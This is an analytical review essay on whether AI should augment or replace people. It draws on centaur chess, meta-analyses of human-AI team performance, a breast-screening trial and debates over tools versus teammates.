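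They also want human experts "in the loop". They call AI systems "idiots savants", expert in a very narrow range, and fear that users will rely on them outside it. This is consistent with their criticism, because these experts would supervise a system in use, not supply it with training data. But an expert whose only job is to catch the machine's mistakes gets no help from it. Such oversight is closer to Licklider's semi-automatic systems than to a partnership.

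### Tools or teammates?

Ben Shneiderman, an American researcher in human-computer interaction, thinks designers should not aim for machine teammates at all. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he dismisses pictures of a human hand shaking a robot's as archaic. He prefers "supertools", such as the digital cameras and Bloomberg financial terminal in his lecture slides. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* explains that he treats automation and human control as separate scales, so a design can score high on both. A camera can set the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer controls the picture. The review places Shneiderman in Engelbart's line and the teammate idea in Licklider's. On this reading, the Centre uses Engelbart's title but follows Licklider in treating the machine as a teammate.

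Shneiderman's best argument, made in his slides, is that only humans are legally and morally liable. In the abstract of his keynote in *HUMAN '22* (2022), the proceedings of a hypertext workshop, he describes a physician who enters a patient's history, test results and symptoms. The system suggests diagnoses, the physician selects among them, and the system returns a refined analysis with recent trials and specialists to consult. The physician can ask colleagues for feedback but remains responsible for what happens.

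Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, made a related argument in a keynote at the Centre's 2022 conference. She argued that ethics and responsibility make sense only between peers, and that "artefacts are never true peers with organisms". If she is right, a team cannot assign part of the blame to its machine member. When the pharmaceutical assistant emails a competitor by mistake, the scientist, the company or the software's maker is responsible.

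Shneiderman also rejects the idea that autonomous machines can exceed any meaningful notion of human intelligence. His position here is much harder to defend. In *Synthetic Expertise*, Fulbright and Walters (2022) list medical tasks, such as detecting lung cancer in X-rays, that they say AI already does better than doctors. But the argument about responsibility does not depend on Shneiderman's claim about intelligence, since a program can outperform a physician without being liable for anything.

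Fulbright and Walters take the opposite side. They argue that Engelbart never meant his artifacts to do high-level thinking, but that newer systems can do it and so act as "peer collaborators". Their "augmentation factor", *A*⁺ = *W*<sub>cog</sub> / *W*<sub>hum</sub>, divides the machine's share of the cognitive work by the human's. The factor rises as machines improve and is undefined when the human share reaches zero, so a partnership based only on ability would be as temporary as the one Licklider described.

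Akata and colleagues give other reasons for wanting machines to be partners. People who do not notice their own biases will not ask a tool to correct them, and a team whose members and tasks keep changing needs machines that can adjust without new instructions. They cite a team that came second in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, as evidence that designing for interdependence works. They call this proof, but one team's ranking could also be due to its engineers or its robot.

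Their reasons support machines that take the initiative, but a machine can do that without being a peer. A smoke alarm, for example, interrupts people but is not their colleague, and Shneiderman's keynote also recommends alerts and suggestions that make users reflect on their goals. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than their vocabularies suggest, and mostly about what a machine may do without approval, such as writing to strangers. Akata and colleagues raise the question of whether AI systems are tools or moral entities but do not settle it.

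Later work from the Centre combines the two views. De Boer and Stork want AI that collaborates with humanities scholars, but they also want scholars to practise "tool criticism" on it by asking what data the system learned from, what its limits are and how small changes in its settings alter the results. Their paper sets out requirements but does not test whether a partner serves scholars better than a tool. A scholar who followed their advice would treat the collaborator as a possibly faulty instrument, much as Shneiderman would.

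## Does the Centre's case for augmenting people rather than replacing them hold?

The Centre wants a person working alongside the machine, whether the machine is a tool or a teammate. Van Harmelen doubts that machines can simply take over people's work, and he thinks society would not like the result if they did. The recent evidence mostly weakens the claims about what machines can do, but it does not bear on the claim about what society would want.

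### Van Harmelen's argument

Van Harmelen opened his 2020 essay for Amsterdam Data Science with forecasts he considered wildly overoptimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in late 2016 that it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists". The Guardian had predicted in 2015 that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. In his later slides, van Harmelen adds Elon Musk's guess, also from 2015, that fully autonomous cars were about three years away. He thinks such predictions reveal a hidden assumption in AI research that machines will replace people.

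The forecasters got the dates wrong, but they may still be right about the outcome. In his 2023 interview with Ammodo, Van Harmelen himself gave the example of American researchers in the 1960s who predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within five years. A computer did so in 1997, some thirty years later than predicted.

His scientific argument is that human and artificial intelligence may differ as much as the flight of birds and the flight of aeroplanes, so one will not neatly replace the other. The comparison makes it plausible that machines will work differently from people, but it doesn't show that they will need people's help, since aeroplanes fly without help from birds. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, played nothing like a grandmaster. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that it evaluated 200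 million possible moves a second. The argument is stronger for jobs that combine many abilities. Van Harmelen mentions empathy and a grasp of context as human strengths, and a program that only reads scans has neither.

In the Ammodo interview he also called it "outdated" to think that machine intelligence will eventually equal human intelligence. He meant partly that human intelligence is the wrong standard for judging machines. That may be so, but an employer thinking of replacing someone compares the work, not the kind of intelligence behind it. As a forecast, the remark is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same interview that he had stopped predicting the future because he had not foreseen ChatGPT.

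Licklider was more cautious and recommended partnership only for an interim period. His case can therefore hold even after much progress in AI, whereas van Harmelen's claims about ability weaken with every task that machines learn to do alone.

The claim about values is that replacement is "socially unattractive". Van Harmelen does not explain in the essay who would find it unattractive or why. He put it as a principle in a 2025 podcast, saying that AI is there "to collaborate with people and not to replace us", according to VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025). A principle about what people should build still needs reasons, even though no test of a machine's ability can refute it.

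### Why helping a person is not enough

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, a program working alone diagnoses 80, and the doctor with the program's advice diagnoses 75. The advice has improved the doctor's results, so this is augmentation, but the hospital would get more correct diagnoses from the program alone. Synergy would require the doctor and the program together to get more than 80 right.

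A doctor who followed the program in a random half of the cases would score 75 on average, halfway between 70 and 80. If the doctor and the program make their mistakes independently, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of cases, so a doctor who always knew which answer to trust would score 94. Working together could therefore add up to 14 points to the program's score of 80, but only if somebody recognises when the program is wrong.

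The Centre's definition requires synergy, because the goals must be ones that neither people nor machines could reach alone. The doctor who scores 75 does better with the program but does not meet this condition.

Researchers often measure something weaker than synergy, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 groups of chess studies and warned that better human performance does not establish synergy. In the 2025 podcast, van Harmelen cited experiments by Centre colleagues in which computers with a theory of mind performed better than computers without one. Those experiments compare two kinds of machine, so they do not show whether there is synergy between a person and a machine.

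### What happened to the centaurs

Akata and colleagues list "centaur" chess, in which a person and a chess program play as one side, among the early successes of collaboration with machines. Kasparov tried the idea in León, Spain, in 1998, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man used a PC to avoid tactical blunders, which left him free to think about strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match could not show synergy, because neither man played against a computer on its own.

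A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament for any mix of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, finishing ahead of grandmasters with more powerful machines. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions. In Engelbart's terms, they had better methodology and training.

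Even in those years, the centaurs did not clearly lead on every measure. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he reports that the teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same moves as Stockfish, but that their average error was slightly larger. Many of the computers had played with longer time limits, which may explain the difference.

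The human partners had helped by comparing different programs and by ruling out sets of moves so that the computer didn't waste time on them. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen thought the advantage was disappearing, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. Akata and colleagues cited centaur chess as a success three years later.

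Correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines, has changed in the same way. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In 2017 he was still able to beat the Russian champion with a move that both people and machines had overlooked. In the world final he tried to outlast the engines with slow manoeuvres, and needed 37 moves to get his opponent to advance one pawn. The rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is grounds for a draw, so he gave it up, and the game was drawn anyway.

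Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* records that the 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, and ten of his opponents now share the title. No finalist won a game by outplaying an opponent in almost three years of play, though this does not prove that the players contributed nothing, because two perfect sides might always draw.

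A partner may still have something to add. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) paired the chess engine Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found a high potential for synergy. A third program learned to recognise the relative strengths of the two. But the whole team is software, so even if humanlike judgement still helps a chess engine, a human may not have to supply it.

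### What experiments on other tasks found

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to other work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. The researchers searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, with 106 experiments and 370 results.

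To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value means the team did worse.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, this time using AI agents for the searching, reading and analysis. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

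| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both reviews AI helped people, but on average the human-AI team did worse than its better member would have done alone. The newer figure for synergy comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies, so they are unlikely to have both found the same pattern by chance.

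The average in the 2024 review combines two opposite results. Teams showed synergy where people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People correctly spotted 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

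If they are right, synergy will get harder to achieve as machines improve, at least while the person has the final say. People had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review. Other arrangements may work better. In the 2026 review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers caution that these studies may have differed in other ways.

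The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also included only experiments in which the person and the AI could each attempt the task alone. This leaves out the cases that matter most for the Centre's definition, tasks that are impossible for either of them alone, because there is no separate score to compare with the team's. The Centre could therefore say that its real aim has not been tested fairly, but its own scenarios are mostly about teaching, caring for patients and searching the literature, which people already do without AI.

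Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer the Centre more hope in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical experiment gave people one session, no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions with such feedback. The estimate for synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither was clearly different from zero.

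The contrast was larger when the AI explained its advice. The estimate was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 with both, though the second figure comes from only 24 results and has a wide margin of error. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. If the pattern holds, explanations need to come with practice, which the Centre's agenda neglects.

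The clearest cases of synergy come from the simpler method of collecting independent judgements from people and machines and combining them statistically. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI systems alone, because people and AI make different mistakes. The centaurs no longer have this advantage. The method also doesn't need most of what the Centre is trying to build, such as a theory of mind, because it only combines separate judgements.

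### Screening for breast cancer

Van Harmelen's first example was radiologists, whom he told Ammodo machines would not replace soon but would help by making suggestions to improve their diagnoses. A Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women now provides good evidence on this. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

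The radiologists also did less work. Interim results had shown a 44 per cent cut in reading, according to a January 2026 report by the news site ecancer. Two readings each for 100 women make 200, and a 44 per cent cut leaves 112. If at least one radiologist read every woman's images, about 88 of the 100 women had only one human reader.

The system therefore augmented one radiologist and replaced much of the second one's work. Whether anyone loses a job depends on what hospitals do with the hours they save. The same is true of the small classroom robots that van Harmelen described to Ammodo, which practise multiplication tables with children so that teachers have more time for individual attention.

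The trial supports van Harmelen's prediction about radiologists, but it had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved or worsened the program's results.

Van Harmelen has another medical example, in which the machine is the weaker partner. In 2020 the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam bought a robotic microscope that followed instruments and recognised spoken commands. Two years later the surgeon Dalibor Vasilic complained to him that the microscope had no information about the plan of the operation, so the surgeon had to adapt to it. This is better evidence for the Centre's research than old newspaper forecasts, because it identifies something surgeons needed and lacked. It is weaker evidence against replacement, because a microscope that understood the operation well enough to anticipate the surgeon would also be a step towards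 one that could do parts of it.

### Work that AI now does alone

Some recent results had no human partner. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that in October 2026 one of its internal models found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time required must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that. People had posed the question, as in Licklider's division of labour, but the model made the central discovery without them.

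The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The professionals still did better on most projects, but their lead shrank so much in thirteen months that it is a weak reason for a programme that runs until 2029. The index does not test teams, so a professional working with the model might do better than either alone.

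### Reasons to stay involved

People may have good reasons to take part in a task even if a machine does it better. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and that an AI may not share human values. If a hospital must have a doctor make the diagnosis, the useful comparison is between the doctor with the program (75) and the doctor alone (70), and the program is worth having. This argument supports augmentation in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require the synergy that the Centre also demands.

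Van Harmelen's experience at the Centre supports part of this. He said in the 2025 podcast that responsibility had probably been the hardest of the four research lines, because shared norms had proved "quite elusive" when researchers tried to turn them into something a computer can use. While that remains true, there is a case for having a person answer for what the system does. Better machines could weaken this argument too, although the question of who is legally liable would remain.

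Some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. People still play chess, although chess engines have been far stronger than them for years, and they have even become better at it. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and by 2010 other players had broken it twenty more times, which Kasparov attributes largely to training with computers and databases. Such training makes players stronger even when they play without a computer. Neither of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews measured this lasting gain, and the 2026 review lists learning and the retention of skills among the things its estimates can't show.

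The chess player's reason is hard to apply to medicine. Someone who plays without an engine accepts worse moves for the pleasure of finding them. In the example of the doctor and the program, keeping the doctor in charge means five more wrong diagnoses in every hundred, and the patients suffer the consequences. Some people might accept that to have a doctor who listens and can be held to account. Others would prefer the program, or would want the doctor to listen and the program to diagnose.
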